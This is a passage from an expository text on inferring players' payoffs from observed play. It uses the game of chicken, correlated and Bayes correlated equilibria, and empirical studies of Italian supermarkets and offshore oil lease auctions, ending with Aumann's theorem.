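The beliefs need not match exactly. If a driver yields when q is 0.6 and dares when q is 0.7, then r is between 3/7 and 2/3. But the observer must see her act on beliefs near the point where she would switch, and she may never hold such beliefs in everyday play. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, illustrate the problem with American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly. A firm's choice reflects its payoffs averaged over what its rival is likely to do, so an observer can separate those payoffs only by seeing the rival behave in different ways. In their data Southwest, the rival, was active in 95.4 per cent of 2,204 route-quarters. Some of the payoff differences that depend on Southwest were identified in principle, but even the best-measured of these had an interval nearly six times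 as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data.

Equations are also sensitive to small changes in behaviour. Suppose Column always dares and Row always yields. Row's behaviour then shows that h is at least 0. If Row instead dares one day in a thousand, exact equilibrium requires her to be indifferent between yielding and crashing, so h must be exactly 0. The identified set shrinks from a half-line to a point, although an observer would need about 3,000 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing Row dare even once. Barbara and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, in the worst case, no finite number of observations is enough to estimate the set for an exact Nash equilibrium. The problem becomes solvable if we assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability. It is also solvable if we require only approximate equilibrium, but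 the number of observations needed then rises as the tolerance shrinks.

Even when every action is common, small sampling errors can change what an observer infers. In 90 days of independent mixing, the expected counts are 40 days of YY, 20 each of YD and DY, and 10 of DD. Suppose the actual counts are 42, 19, 19 and 10. The lower bound on r is then 10/19, or about 0.53, and the upper bound is 19/42, or about 0.45. No positive value of r satisfies both. An observer who took the counts as exact probabilities would conclude that the drivers did not care what happened or that they wanted to match each other's actions, even though they were playing chicken.

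### The error of assuming independence

The last column of the table gives the estimate of r made by an observer who records only how often each driver yields and wrongly assumes that the drivers mix independently. If they did, the other driver's frequency of yielding, q, would equal 1/(1 + r), so she estimates r as (1 − q)/q. Drivers who follow the 5.25 device yield three times in four, so her estimate is 1/3. With the fair coin it is 1, and with the 3.6 device it is 3/2, three times the true value. With the three cards she gets the correct value, 1/2, but only because that device happens to have the same yielding frequency as the mixed equilibrium.

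Her mistake is to use the overall frequency of yielding instead of the driver's belief. Under the 5.25 device, Column yields on three-quarters of all days, but when Row hears Y, she believes that Column will yield with probability 2/3, and when she hears D, she is certain of it.

The mistaken estimate always lies inside the identified set, which makes the mistake hard to notice. For Row, the estimate is

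[p(YD) + p(DD)] / [p(YY) + p(DY)].

The estimate is the sum of the numerators of the two bounds, p(YD)/p(YY) and p(DD)/p(DY), divided by the sum of their denominators, so it always falls between them. Drivers who obey the device can therefore never contradict the estimate. The observer has picked one value from the range between the bounds and treated it as a measurement.

The problem matters when someone uses the estimate to choose a new device. Suppose a traffic engineer has watched drivers follow the 5.25 device and believes that r is 1/3. If she were right, drivers would still follow a device that raised the probability of mutual yielding to 3/5, with 1/5 each for YD and DY. But a driver who hears Y from this new device thinks the other will yield with probability 3/4. Under the true payoffs, the driver expects 5.25 from daring and 5 from yielding, and so dares. An engineer who has watched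 the fair coin and believes that r is 1 would make the opposite mistake, rejecting the 5.25 device although drivers would have followed it.

Recording the actions in pairs exposes the error much sooner. If two drivers independently yielded three times in four, they would crash on one day in sixteen, and the chance of no crashes in 100 days would be less than one in six hundred. One should not expect independence anyway. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices are not independent, and give this as a reason to base inference on other kinds of equilibrium.

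### Payoffs that fit any behaviour

If g and h are both zero, every obedience constraint holds for any correlation device. A driver who does not care what happens at the junction loses nothing by following her recommendation. Ziani and colleagues generalise this example to a game in which each player's payoff is the same for every outcome. Such a game is consistent with any set of observed correlated equilibria, however large or varied. The problem is older than inverse game theory. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) note in *Computational Rationalization* that even for a single decision-maker, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour appear rational.

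Researchers usually exclude such answers by assumption. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the numbers that describe a player's payoffs to add up to one, so they cannot all be zero. In chicken this would still allow a payoff of 1/4 for every outcome. They recognise that constant payoffs can satisfy their condition and suggest adding a further criterion for choosing among solutions. We could instead set h equal to 1 and estimate g. That excludes indifference, but only because we have assumed that the driver minds crashing. The assumption is easy to accept for drivers but would be harder to accept for laboratory volunteers who receive the same fee whatever they do.

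Behaviour also doesn't reveal the scale of utility, so the table gives values for r and not for g or h. More drastic changes to the payoffs can affect behaviour. Squaring Row's payoffs, for example, keeps them in the same order but changes g to 13 and h to 4, which raises r to 13/4. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considered rules that transform the payoffs separately for each player and strategy. He proved that such a rule leaves best replies unchanged in every game only if it is positive affine, meaning that it multiplies payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant.

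### The same behaviour with different welfare

The amount added may depend on what the other players do. Suppose we add W(Y) to Row's payoff whenever Column yields and W(D) whenever Column dares. Row receives the same addition whether she yields or dares, so g and h do not change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, conclude that no behavioural data of the kind they consider could reveal such a term, even if the observer could pay the players and send them signals. They call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by terms of this kind. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, use a broader notion of equivalence that also allows each player's payoffs to be rescaled. Row has four payoffs in chicken, and her behaviour cannot determine the two values of W or the scale, so the most an observer could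 recover is r.

The missing numbers are the ones we need in order to judge whether a device is good for the drivers. Suppose each driver finds it embarrassing when another driver gives way, whatever she then does herself. To represent this, subtract 5 from each driver's payoff whenever the other yields:

| | Column yields (Y) | Column dares (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields (Y)** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
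| **Row dares (D)** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Daring against a driver who yields still gains 2 − 1 = 1, and yielding to a driver who dares still gains 2 − 0 = 2. The game has the same Nash and correlated equilibria as before. An observer would see no difference in how the drivers responded to any device, even though the drivers' expected payoffs from the devices have changed.

| Pattern of play | Each driver's payoff in the original game | Each driver's payoff after subtracting 5 when the other yields |
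|---|---|---|
| 5.25 device | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| Three cards | 5 | 5/3 |
| Independent mixing | 14/3 | 4/3 |
| Fair coin | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3.6 device | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The three-card device used to give each driver an expected payoff of 5, compared with 4.5 from the coin. It now gives 5/3, compared with 2 from the coin, so the drivers would be better off with the coin. Even the device that used to give 3.6, with a crash one day in five, now gives more than the one that used to give 5.25. An observer who sees drivers obey the three-card device therefore cannot tell whether replacing it with a traffic light would help or harm them.

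Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call the part of a game that depends only on the others' actions its nonstrategic component. They show that changing this component can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Our subtraction does this for the pure equilibria of chicken. Mutual yielding was Pareto optimal in the original game but was not an equilibrium. In the new game, the only Pareto optimal outcomes of the four are the two in which exactly one driver yields. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, prove a related result about cautious players, who choose the strategy with the best worst case. For any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, the paper constructs a strategically equivalent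 game in which that equilibrium gives the same payoffs as before, but two cautious players would do at least as well as in the equilibrium.

An observer can still compare a driver's welfare under two patterns of play if the other driver yields equally often in both. The subtraction lowers a driver's expected payoff by 5 times the frequency with which the other yields, so it leaves the difference between the two patterns unchanged. For Row, that difference is g times the difference in p(DY), minus h times the difference in p(DD). Column yields two times in three both with the three cards and with independent mixing. The three cards make DY more likely by 1/9 and a crash less likely by 1/9, so Row gains (g + h)/9, which is 1/3 in both versions of the game. An observer who knows only that g and h are positive can therefore say that the three cards are better for the drivers than independent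 mixing with the same frequencies. She cannot make such a comparison with the coin, because the drivers yield less often under it.

An observer would also find it hard to tell from play whether the drivers care about each other. Selfish drivers with the payoffs in our original table have r = 1/2, but drivers who care about each other can have the same r. Suppose the driver who wins gets 12 rather than 7, and each driver adds half of the other's result to her own. Mutual yielding is then worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her, yielding to a driver who dares is worth 2 + 6 = 8, daring against a driver who yields is worth 12 + 1 = 13, and a crash is worth 0. Now g is 4, h is 8, and r is again 1/2. These fairly generous drivers would follow the same devices as the selfish ones, and an observer could tell them apart only with independent evidence of what each outcome meant for each driver personally.

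Direct information about payoffs would fill many of these gaps. Ziani and colleagues consider an observer who learns each player's average payoff in every equilibrium she sees, such as a firm's quarterly revenue or a commuter's time in traffic. Row has four unknown payoffs, so four sufficiently different equilibria are enough. If Row gets 2 when she always yields to a driver who dares, and 7 when the roles are reversed, then u(Y,D) is 2 and u(D,Y) is 7. Her average of 5.25 under the 5.25 device then implies that u(Y,Y) is 6, and her average of 14/3 under independent mixing implies that u(D,D) is 0. If the four equilibria are nearly alike, small errors in the averages cause large errors in the payoffs. Also, time in traffic measures a commuter's utility only if time is all she cares about.

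### Whose preferences does the device reflect?

An observer can easily mistake the mediator's aims for the players'. Suppose whoever fills the hat wants Row to go first most days, perhaps because she is on the main road, and so puts in one YD card and nine DY cards. Row then goes first nine days in ten, and one might take her for the more aggressive driver. An observer who assumed independent mixing would instead conclude that Row was by far the more afraid of crashing, relative to her wish to win. Column yields nine times in ten, so the observer would estimate Row's r at 1/9. Row yields one time in ten, so the observer would estimate Column's r at 9. Both conclusions are unfounded, because the drivers' obedience shows only that neither g nor h is negative for either of them.

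Zhang and colleagues model the mediator's preferences separately from the players'. The principal, who acts as mediator, has its own utility function and tries to maximise that utility minus its payments to the players. The players' incentives limit what the principal can achieve, but they do not determine what it wants. In chicken, a mediator who cared only about preventing crashes would be equally happy with the three cards, the coin, the 5.25 device or an order that Row should always go first. We therefore learn nothing from her choice alone about how the drivers would rank these options.

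We could learn more from the choice of device if we knew the mediator's aims. Suppose that she knows r and wants to maximise the drivers' combined payoff, and that this payoff is highest when both yield. The best device then draws YY, YD and DY in the proportions 1 : r : r. From the 5.25 device we would correctly deduce that r is 1/2, where obedience alone gave us only an upper bound. But from the three cards we would wrongly deduce that r is 1. A mediator who knew that r was 1/2 might still prefer the three cards, because they leave a margin for mistakes in the draw. The additional precision comes entirely from the assumption about the mediator. Ziani and colleagues make no such assumption. They assume that play is in some equilibrium, without specifying how the players or anyone else selected it.

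### What the bounds assume

The bounds use the device's true probabilities, so they require the drivers to believe those probabilities and to expect each other to obey. Alanqary and colleagues build this into their model by having the mediator announce the distribution before each draw. Real drivers may hold different beliefs. A driver whose r is 3/2 yields only if she thinks the other will yield with probability 0.4 or less. If she understood the three-card device and expected the other driver to obey, she would dare after hearing Y. But if she thinks there is a second YD card in the hat, her q after hearing Y is 1/3, and she yields. She would also yield if she had the cards right but expected the other driver to ignore a Y one time in four, since q would then be 3/8. In both cases, an observer who trusts the device's probabilities concludes that her r is at most 1. As before, the observer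 must also know which signals the drivers received.

A second requirement is that the drivers choose best replies. Waugh and colleagues warn that real people are imperfect, and that their behaviour may not be optimal for any non-trivial payoffs. One response is to let players make mistakes that depend on the stakes. In a model that Alanqary and colleagues call quantal response, a player may follow the recommendation or switch to any action that is at least as good, and the more she would gain by switching, the more likely she is to do so. The observer then learns nothing from a single act of obedience, since the player might have obeyed even though she would have gained by switching. The observer has to watch long enough to be confident that the player never switches.

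Players might also follow some rule other than maximising expected utility. A cautious driver, for example, maximises the expected payoff she can guarantee herself. With our original payoffs she always yields, which guarantees her 2, whereas daring could leave her with 0. After we subtract 5 whenever the other driver yields, always yielding guarantees only 1, so she instead yields with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected payoff of 4/3. The subtraction changes her behaviour, although it doesn't affect drivers who choose best replies. Whether play can reveal a payoff term that depends only on the others' actions therefore depends on how the players decide.

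We have also assumed that a driver cares only about the outcome, not about obedience itself. Suppose disobeying lowers her payoff by k, through guilt or fear of the police. With the three cards, a driver who hears Y now yields if g is at most h + 2k. If h is 2 and k is 1, g could be as high as 4 and r as high as 2, but an observer who ignored k would conclude that r is at most 1. The observer would infer a stronger fear of crashing, relative to the wish to win, than the driver's behaviour justifies. This error matters if the engineer later removes the signals, because the driver will still fear crashing but will no longer be deterred by guilt or the police.

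Treating each day as a separate game is reasonable for strangers at a junction but less so for neighbours who meet there every morning. A neighbour may yield today in the hope that the other will yield tomorrow. Liu and Lin study this problem in games where actions affect the players' future circumstances. A choice then reflects both the immediate payoff and the value of what follows, and different combinations of the two can often produce the same behaviour. They prove that an observer cannot separate the two just by seeing rivals behave in many different ways, unless she already knows something about the structure of the payoffs. Without that knowledge, she must also see the players under at least two different rules for how today's actions affect tomorrow's situation. She can then learn how a player would respond to given opponents in a specified new situation, but not the player's absolute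 level of welfare.

Finally, an observer who combines evidence from different days or devices assumes that the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a driver's r is 0.4 in spring, when the mediator uses the 5.25 device, and 0.6 in autumn, when the mediator uses the 3.6 device. The driver obeys both times, so the observer learns that r is at most 1/2 in spring and at least 1/2 in autumn. If she assumes that r hasn't changed, she concludes that it is exactly 1/2, which is wrong for both seasons. Ziani and colleagues allow payoffs to differ between observations by up to some known amount, which gives a wider set of answers. If the observer had allowed r to differ from a central value by up to 0.1, she would have concluded only that the central value was between 0.4 and 0.6.

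## Inference when the observer cannot see the signal

Suppose the observer only has a camera at the junction. It shows YY, YD and DY on a third of the days each, and no crashes. The mediator may be using the three cards. But the camera would show the same frequencies if she used the 5.25 device on two days in three and the fair coin on the third, telling both drivers each morning which one she was using. The 5.25 device would contribute 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to YY and 1/6 each to YD and DY, and the coin would add another 1/6 each to YD and DY, bringing each to 1/3.

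A driver who hears Y thinks the other will yield with probability 1/2 under the cards but 2/3 on a 5.25 day, so if she obeys, r is at most 1 in the first case and at most 1/2 in the second. An observer who has only the film should report the wider bound, r ≤ 1, because it holds in both cases. She can treat each driver's own action as all that the driver was told, because recommendations can stand in for any signals. The resulting bound is less precise but still correct. Guessing the signals is riskier, because an observer who assumed the mixed arrangement when the mediator was using cards would wrongly rule out every r between 1/2 and 1.

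This reasoning assumes the payoffs are the same every day. In practice, one driver may be late for work, or the road may be icy, and each driver may know something about the other's circumstances. Economists who study firms have the same problem, since their data record what the firms did but rarely what the firms knew about each other.

### Bayes correlated equilibrium

The state θ is everything that affects payoffs and varies from day to day. An information structure specifies which signals each player may receive and how likely they are in each state. There are too many information structures to try one at a time, because a signal can carry information about the state, about the other player's information, and so on without end.

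A Bayes correlated equilibrium makes it unnecessary to list them. It is a joint distribution ψ of actions and states that meets two conditions. The first is obedience. For every player i, recommendation aᵢ and alternative bᵢ,

Σ ψ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over the states as well as the other players' actions. The other condition is consistency: for each state, the probabilities in ψ must add up to the true probability of that state. We can imagine a mediator who knows the state and uses it in choosing her recommendations, but who cannot change how often the road is icy. If we know that the players have some information of their own, such as their own payoffs, obedience must hold separately for each thing they might know. With a single state, the definition reduces to ordinary correlated equilibrium.

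Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proved that a distribution of actions and states is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if some information structure, which may give players any extra information, has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that produces it. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best reply given her signal and the others' strategies. The proof replaces signals with recommendations, as for ordinary correlated equilibrium. *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) restates the theorem.

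To test a guess about the payoffs and the probabilities of the states, the observer solves a linear programme to check whether any ψ satisfies both conditions and matches the observed frequencies of actions. This requires only weak assumptions about the players' information, but she still has to assume that they agree on the probabilities of states and signals and that they play an equilibrium. Some later methods replace the equilibrium assumption with a limit on the players' regret.

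### From point estimates to bounds

Two firms deciding whether to open in a small town are playing a game close to chicken, in which entering corresponds to daring and each firm would like to enter if the other stays out. *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) uses a simple version of this game to show what can go wrong when an observer assumes too much. A firm that stays out earns 0. A firm that enters alone earns an amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and it earns 1/2 less if its rival enters too. The observer wants to estimate this loss of 1/2 from how often both firms enter.

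If each firm knows only its own draw, it enters when the draw is above 1/5. Its rival then enters with probability 2/5, so the expected loss from competition is 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5, which equals the marginal firm's draw. Both firms enter 4/25 of the time. An observer who wrongly believes that the firms know each other's draws will think that both enter only when each can make money despite the other. If the loss is d, this happens with probability [(1 − d)/2]². Setting this equal to 4/25 gives d = 0.2, less than half the true value. She takes the frequency of joint entry as evidence that competition does little harm, when in fact the firms enter together because neither knows the other's draw.

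| What the observer assumes | Estimate if the firms really know both draws | Estimate if each really knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Firms know both draws | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Each firm knows only its own draw | no value fits | 0.50 |
| Each knows its own draw and perhaps more | 0.47 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |

The last row is the only one where both columns contain the true value. But Magnolfi and Roncoroni did not consider losses above 1, so the upper limits are uninformative, and the observer learns only a lower bound on a firm's loss from competition.

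The observer can infer more if she sees variables that affect one firm's profits without directly affecting the other's. In a simulated game where the true loss was 1 and the firms knew each other's profits, the bounds on the loss were 0.82 to 2.19 when such a variable could take the values −1, 0 and 1. They narrowed to 0.88 to 1.06 when the values were −3, 0 and 3. At the extreme values, one firm is nearly certain to enter or nearly certain to stay out, whatever signal it received. The action its rival faces is then almost known, so hidden information about the firm hardly matters.

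### Supermarkets in Italy

Magnolfi and Roncoroni applied the method to 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013. They sorted the chains into cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French groups, and recorded whether each type had at least one large supermarket in each market. Profits could depend on the size of the market, whether it had a large shopping mall, whether it was in the group's home region, and which rivals were present. They assumed that each group knew its own profits and the distribution of its rivals' profits, and allowed for any additional information it might have. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for how much each group's presence changes its rivals' profits, in units that have no direct meaning in euros.

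| | Any further information | Groups know each other's profits | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives present | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 | −0.55 to 0.47 |
| Italian groups present | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 | −1.08 to −0.29 |
| French groups present | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 | 1.73 to 3.51 |
| Correlation of unobserved profitability | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.99 | assumed to be 0 |

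The weaker assumptions allow for much stronger competition, as in the simple example. The last column implies that supermarkets gain when a French rival opens nearby, which is hard to believe. That model also assumes that the unobserved parts of the groups' profits are unrelated. If unobserved factors make some towns good places for any supermarket, the model cannot attribute the groups' similar choices to those factors. One of the few remaining explanations is that the groups profit from being near each other.

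In theory, the intervals in the middle column should lie inside those in the first, because the first column allows for complete knowledge among other possibilities. Some do not, and Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that the reason is sampling error or a false assumption of complete knowledge.

The choice of assumption also affected the policy conclusion. Eight small markets had a mall but no large supermarket, and the question was whether removing the mall would bring supermarkets in. Under complete knowledge, the highest probability of at least two groups entering rose by between 0.07 and 0.40 on average. With any further information allowed, the change was between −0.42 and 0.24, so removing the malls might have made such entry less likely. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, an earlier study of grocery stores, also found that restrictive assumptions about information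 could give qualitatively misleading predictions. Both results concern what we can safely conclude, and neither shows that malls are harmless. The Italian study also assumes that mall locations are unrelated to supermarkets' unobserved prospects, which its authors call a strong assumption.

Assuming more about behaviour can recover some of the lost precision. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) uses a stricter condition, Bayes stable equilibrium, under which players do not want to change their actions even after seeing what the others did. This suits supermarket chains, which can see their rivals' shops and reconsider, better than drivers at a junction, who cannot. In chicken the condition excludes the three cards, since after YY each driver would wish she had dared. The identified set is never wider than the one from Bayes correlated equilibrium. *Identification and Estimation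 of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) extends the original approach to games that continue over time, where the computation is harder because the problem is no longer a single linear programme.

### Bids for oil leases

Bids in an auction depend on what bidders know as well as what they want. A low bid for drilling rights may mean that there is little oil, or that the bidder has reason to expect weak competition. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) allows bidders to have any information about the value of a lease and about each other, and allows this information to differ from one auction to the next. Bids pooled across such auctions still fit a Bayes correlated equilibrium, because a mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

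Bids can sometimes reveal the average value of an object even when the observer cannot see the bidders' signals. Suppose two bidders compete for a lease that is worth the same to both, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The winning bid is always 5. If the average value were below 5, at least one bidder would be losing money and would do better to bid nothing. If it were above 5, a bidder who sometimes loses could earn more by bidding a penny more and winning every time. The average value is therefore exactly 5, whatever the bidders know, but the spread of values around it could be almost anything. In simulations with more varied bids, Tamer and colleagues also recovered the average accurately but obtained only loose bounds on the spread, unless they assumed a particular shape for the distribution.

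Tamer and colleagues took their real data from sales of offshore oil leases in Louisiana and Texas. Of 3,036 auctions, 584 had exactly two bidders, whose bids averaged $991 an acre. They dropped auctions with bids above $20,000 an acre and assumed that values followed a normal distribution cut off at zero and $40,000. They found that the mean of that distribution could be anything from zero to about $4,000 an acre, and its standard deviation anything from near zero to about $6,000. These ranges are wide, but much narrower than the ones they started with.

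They also consider private values, where the lease is worth a different amount to each bidder and these amounts are independent. If bids can take any value, a bidder chooses hers so that a tiny change in either direction brings no gain, and this gives an equation rather than an inequality:

v = b + G(b | b)/g(b | b).

Here v is her value, b is her bid, G(b | b) is the probability that her rivals all bid less than b when she bids b, and g(b | b) is the corresponding density (unrelated to the g in chicken). The observer can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the bids. The answer is exact because the bidder, like the indifferent driver, is at the margin. However, the derivation assumes that, given her bid, her value is independent of her rivals' bids. This may be false if the rivals have learned something about her value, so the result does not hold for quite every information structure.

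### Predicting play after a policy change

To predict how drivers will respond to a change at the junction, a traffic engineer needs to know which of the two mediators produced the film. Suppose the change raises the payoff from winning from 7 to 7.2, so that r rises from 1/2 to 0.6. Drivers who follow the three cards will still follow them. In the mixed arrangement, a driver who hears Y on a 5.25 day now expects 7.2 × 2/3 = 4.8 from daring and 4.67 from yielding if the other driver still obeys, so she dares and the old pattern breaks down. Because the film is identical under both mediators, the engineer cannot tell from it which will happen, even if she knows the payoffs exactly.

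One cautious approach allows the players to have any information after the game changes, regardless of what they had before. Magnolfi and Roncoroni made their main predictions this way. Bergemann and colleagues instead assume that the information stays the same, although the observer does not know what it is. In what they call the linked game, the players choose actions in the old and new games at the same time, using the same signals, and receive the sum of the two payoffs. A mediator recommends an action in each game to each player, who must not want to change either action after hearing both. The recommendations for the old game must also match the data. The predictions are the patterns of play in the new game that meet these conditions, and linear programming can find their limits.

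The simplest example has one player, a worker deciding whether to take a job. The job is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than staying at home. The worker takes three-quarters of the good jobs and a quarter of the bad ones, so she has partial information about the job's value. Suppose the government pays her 1/4 for taking any job.

If her information could change freely, her expected payoff could be anything from 1/4, when she knows nothing, to 5/8, when she knows everything. If her information stays the same, her payoff must be between 3/8 and 7/16, a range one-sixth as wide. At the lower limit, she always receives a hint that is right three times in four. At the upper limit, she knows the truth half the time and knows nothing the other half. Both possibilities fit her original choices equally well. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019)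 also uses the one-player version of Bayes correlated equilibrium to estimate the preferences of people whose information may differ in unknown ways.

With two players, the data can rule out some possibilities for what each knows about the other. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, each of two firms has an entry cost of 0 or 2, and all four cost combinations are equally likely. Before costs, a firm earns 3 if it enters alone and 1 if both enter. Each firm enters only when its cost is low. A high-cost firm would gain 1 by entering alone and lose 1 by entering alongside its rival, so it expects 0 from entering if it thinks its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out. Any information that shifted these odds would sometimes make entry profitable. Since high-cost firms never enter, they cannot be getting such information.

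Holding information fixed helped in the Italian study too, narrowing the predicted ranges by an average of 20 per cent when the payoffs were set at their best-fitting values. For most of the eight markets, the highest and lowest possible numbers of groups both fell when the mall was removed, which if anything points against removing it. But the assumption is suitable only if the policy leaves information unchanged. A new car park may do that, but a new traffic light gives drivers a new signal.

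### Pooled equilibria and pooled games

A hidden signal can also be a difference between groups that the observer has mixed together. Suppose all pairs play our original game, and each has settled into one of its pure equilibria. In half of the pairs Row always yields and Column always dares, and in the other half they do the reverse. The pooled record is half YD and half DY, as if every pair were coordinating on a fair coin toss.

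Any mixture of correlated equilibria of the same game is also a correlated equilibrium, so the observer learns what she would learn from a real coin, that g and h are not negative. She would go wrong only if she assumed the coin was real and expected each pair to take turns.

Now suppose that the pairs play different games. In half of them both drivers are cautious, with g = −1 and h = 4, so each prefers to yield whatever the other does. In the rest both are in a hurry, with g = 3 and h = −1, so each prefers to dare whatever the other does. The pool is half YY and half DD. An observer who thinks that everyone is playing one game applies the usual constraints:

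- after Y, h × 0 ≥ g × 1/2, so g cannot be positive;
- after D, g × 0 ≥ h × 1/2, so h cannot be positive.

The observer wrongly concludes that, unless the drivers are indifferent, they prefer to do the same as each other. A cautious driver would yield to a driver who dared, and a hurried one would dare against a driver who yielded, so neither prefers to match. Her conclusion is also wrong for the average payoffs, g = 1 and h = 1.5, because a driver with those payoffs would be playing chicken.

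The convexity that made the first pool harmless applies only within a single game. To deal with the second pool, the observer has to include the type of pair in the state θ and require obedience separately for drivers who know they are cautious and drivers who know they are in a hurry. The true payoffs then fit, but so do many others, including payoffs under which drivers do not care what the other driver does.

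### Separating hidden signals from hidden payoffs

The sum g + h measures how the drivers' choices interact, because the expected advantage of daring, gq − h(1 − q), equals (g + h)q − h. When g + h is positive, as in chicken, daring becomes more attractive as the other driver becomes more likely to yield. When it is negative, each driver is drawn towards doing what the other does.

de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, devised a test for this sign that does not require the observer to specify the form of the payoffs or how players come to choose one equilibrium over another. Correlated actions can reveal the sign for the following reason. If the drivers' private information is independent and every pair plays the same equilibrium, their actions are independent too. If some pairs play one equilibrium and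 some another, the actions in the pool are correlated. In chicken, Row dares more in the equilibrium where Column yields more, so YD and DY are overrepresented. If drivers like to match, YY and DD are overrepresented instead. Correlation thus serves as evidence of multiple equilibria, and its direction gives the sign of g + h.

The test gives the right answer for the pool of YD and DY pairs but the wrong one for the cautious and hurried pairs, because it assumes that private signals are independent given the circumstances the observer can see. In the cautious and hurried pairs, each driver's temperament predicts the other's, and the observer can see neither. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) notes that independent private information implies independent choices in similar observed circumstances, and that data often contradict this. Either multiple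 equilibria or related payoffs could explain the contradiction. If we allow private information to be correlated in any way, equilibrium play can explain almost any pattern of choices.

A hidden device makes the sign less hard to infer than hidden payoffs do. If all pairs have the same positive g and h, multiplying Row's two obedience constraints gives p(YD) × p(DY) ≥ p(YY) × p(DD), so no device can make drivers in chicken match each other more often than chance. An excess of YY and DD therefore means that the payoffs vary or that the game is not chicken. But the absence of such an excess does not show that all pairs are playing chicken with the same payoffs. If half the pairs combine a cautious Row with a hurried Column, and the rest a hurried Row with a cautious Column, the record again looks as if a fair coin had chosen between YD and DY, although every driver has an action she always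 prefers.

Watching the same pairs for longer would help with some of these cases. Under a real coin, each pair sometimes plays YD and sometimes DY, whereas each pair in the pools keeps playing the same outcome. This assumes that a driver's payoffs do not change from day to day, since a pair's play could also vary because one driver is sometimes late.

An observer cannot distinguish pairs with different habits from pairs with different payoffs by watching the same pairs repeatedly, but might be able to by giving the drivers new partners. For example, an observer could pair a Row who always yields, from a cautious pair, with a Column who always dares, from a hurried pair. If both prefer those actions whatever their partner does, neither will change. If they prefer to match their partner's action, at least one has a reason to switch. The test works only if drivers keep the same payoffs when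 they are moved. If the cautious pairs were cautious because their junction was icy, moving them would change the game.

When the observer cannot rearrange the players, she can look for a change that affects only one player's payoff. If Row becomes more eager to dare and Column responds by yielding more, Column must care what Row does. This inference requires that Column know about the change and that the change be unrelated to any hidden differences between pairs. Magnolfi and Roncoroni use similar variation to limit how much of the similarity in firms' choices could come from shared information rather than shared profitability. If two firms keep making the same choice even where their measurable prospects are very different, their unmeasured prospects are probably related. In one simulation, the true correlation between the firms' unmeasured prospects was 0.8, and the method placed it between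 0.12 and 0.8. For the Italian supermarkets the lower limit was 0.36, so shared information alone could not explain why the groups so often chose the same towns.

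## Correlated play without a device

Most drivers who meet at a junction have no mediator. Their actions can still be correlated, perhaps because both heard the same traffic report or because they have met there every morning for years. The bounds on r came from the obedience constraints, so an observer can use the bounds here only if she has reason to think the constraints still hold. Theorists have derived the constraints from what rational players believe, the bets they would accept and the way they learn.

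### Aumann's theorem

Suppose Row's football team plays at home on a third of evenings, Column's on a different third, and neither on the rest. Each driver knows only whether their own team has played, and dares if it has and yields otherwise. They never crash, and YY, YD and DY are equally likely. The drivers behave as if they were following the three cards, and have the same reasons to do so, though nobody designed the arrangement or told them what to do.

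Aumann proved that, under certain premises, players always behave as if they were following some correlated equilibrium. He starts from a set of possible states of the world, each of which describes everything the players might be uncertain about, including what each of them does. Each player knows some facts about the true state, including her own action, and cannot tell apart the states that agree on those facts. Before learning anything, all the players assign the same probabilities to the states, known as the common prior. In every state, each player's action maximises her expected payoff given what she knows. Aumann shows that this amounts to common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that Aumann also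 implicitly assumes that the players' choices and beliefs are causally independent.

The proof uses the earlier argument that a mediator can replace signals with recommendations. Yielding is a best reply given anything Row might know when she yields, so it is also a best reply on average. This is her obedience constraint for Y, and the other three constraints follow in the same way. Because the drivers share a prior, the weights in these averages are the same for both, so a single joint distribution satisfies all four constraints.

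Aumann includes the players' own choices in the state of the world because his model describes the point of view of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will choose. Including them does not mean that someone has already decided them. Nor does a player think that her own choice affects anyone else's. When Row yields, she thinks it more likely than before that Column will dare, but only because she has learned that her team did not play, which is also why she yields.

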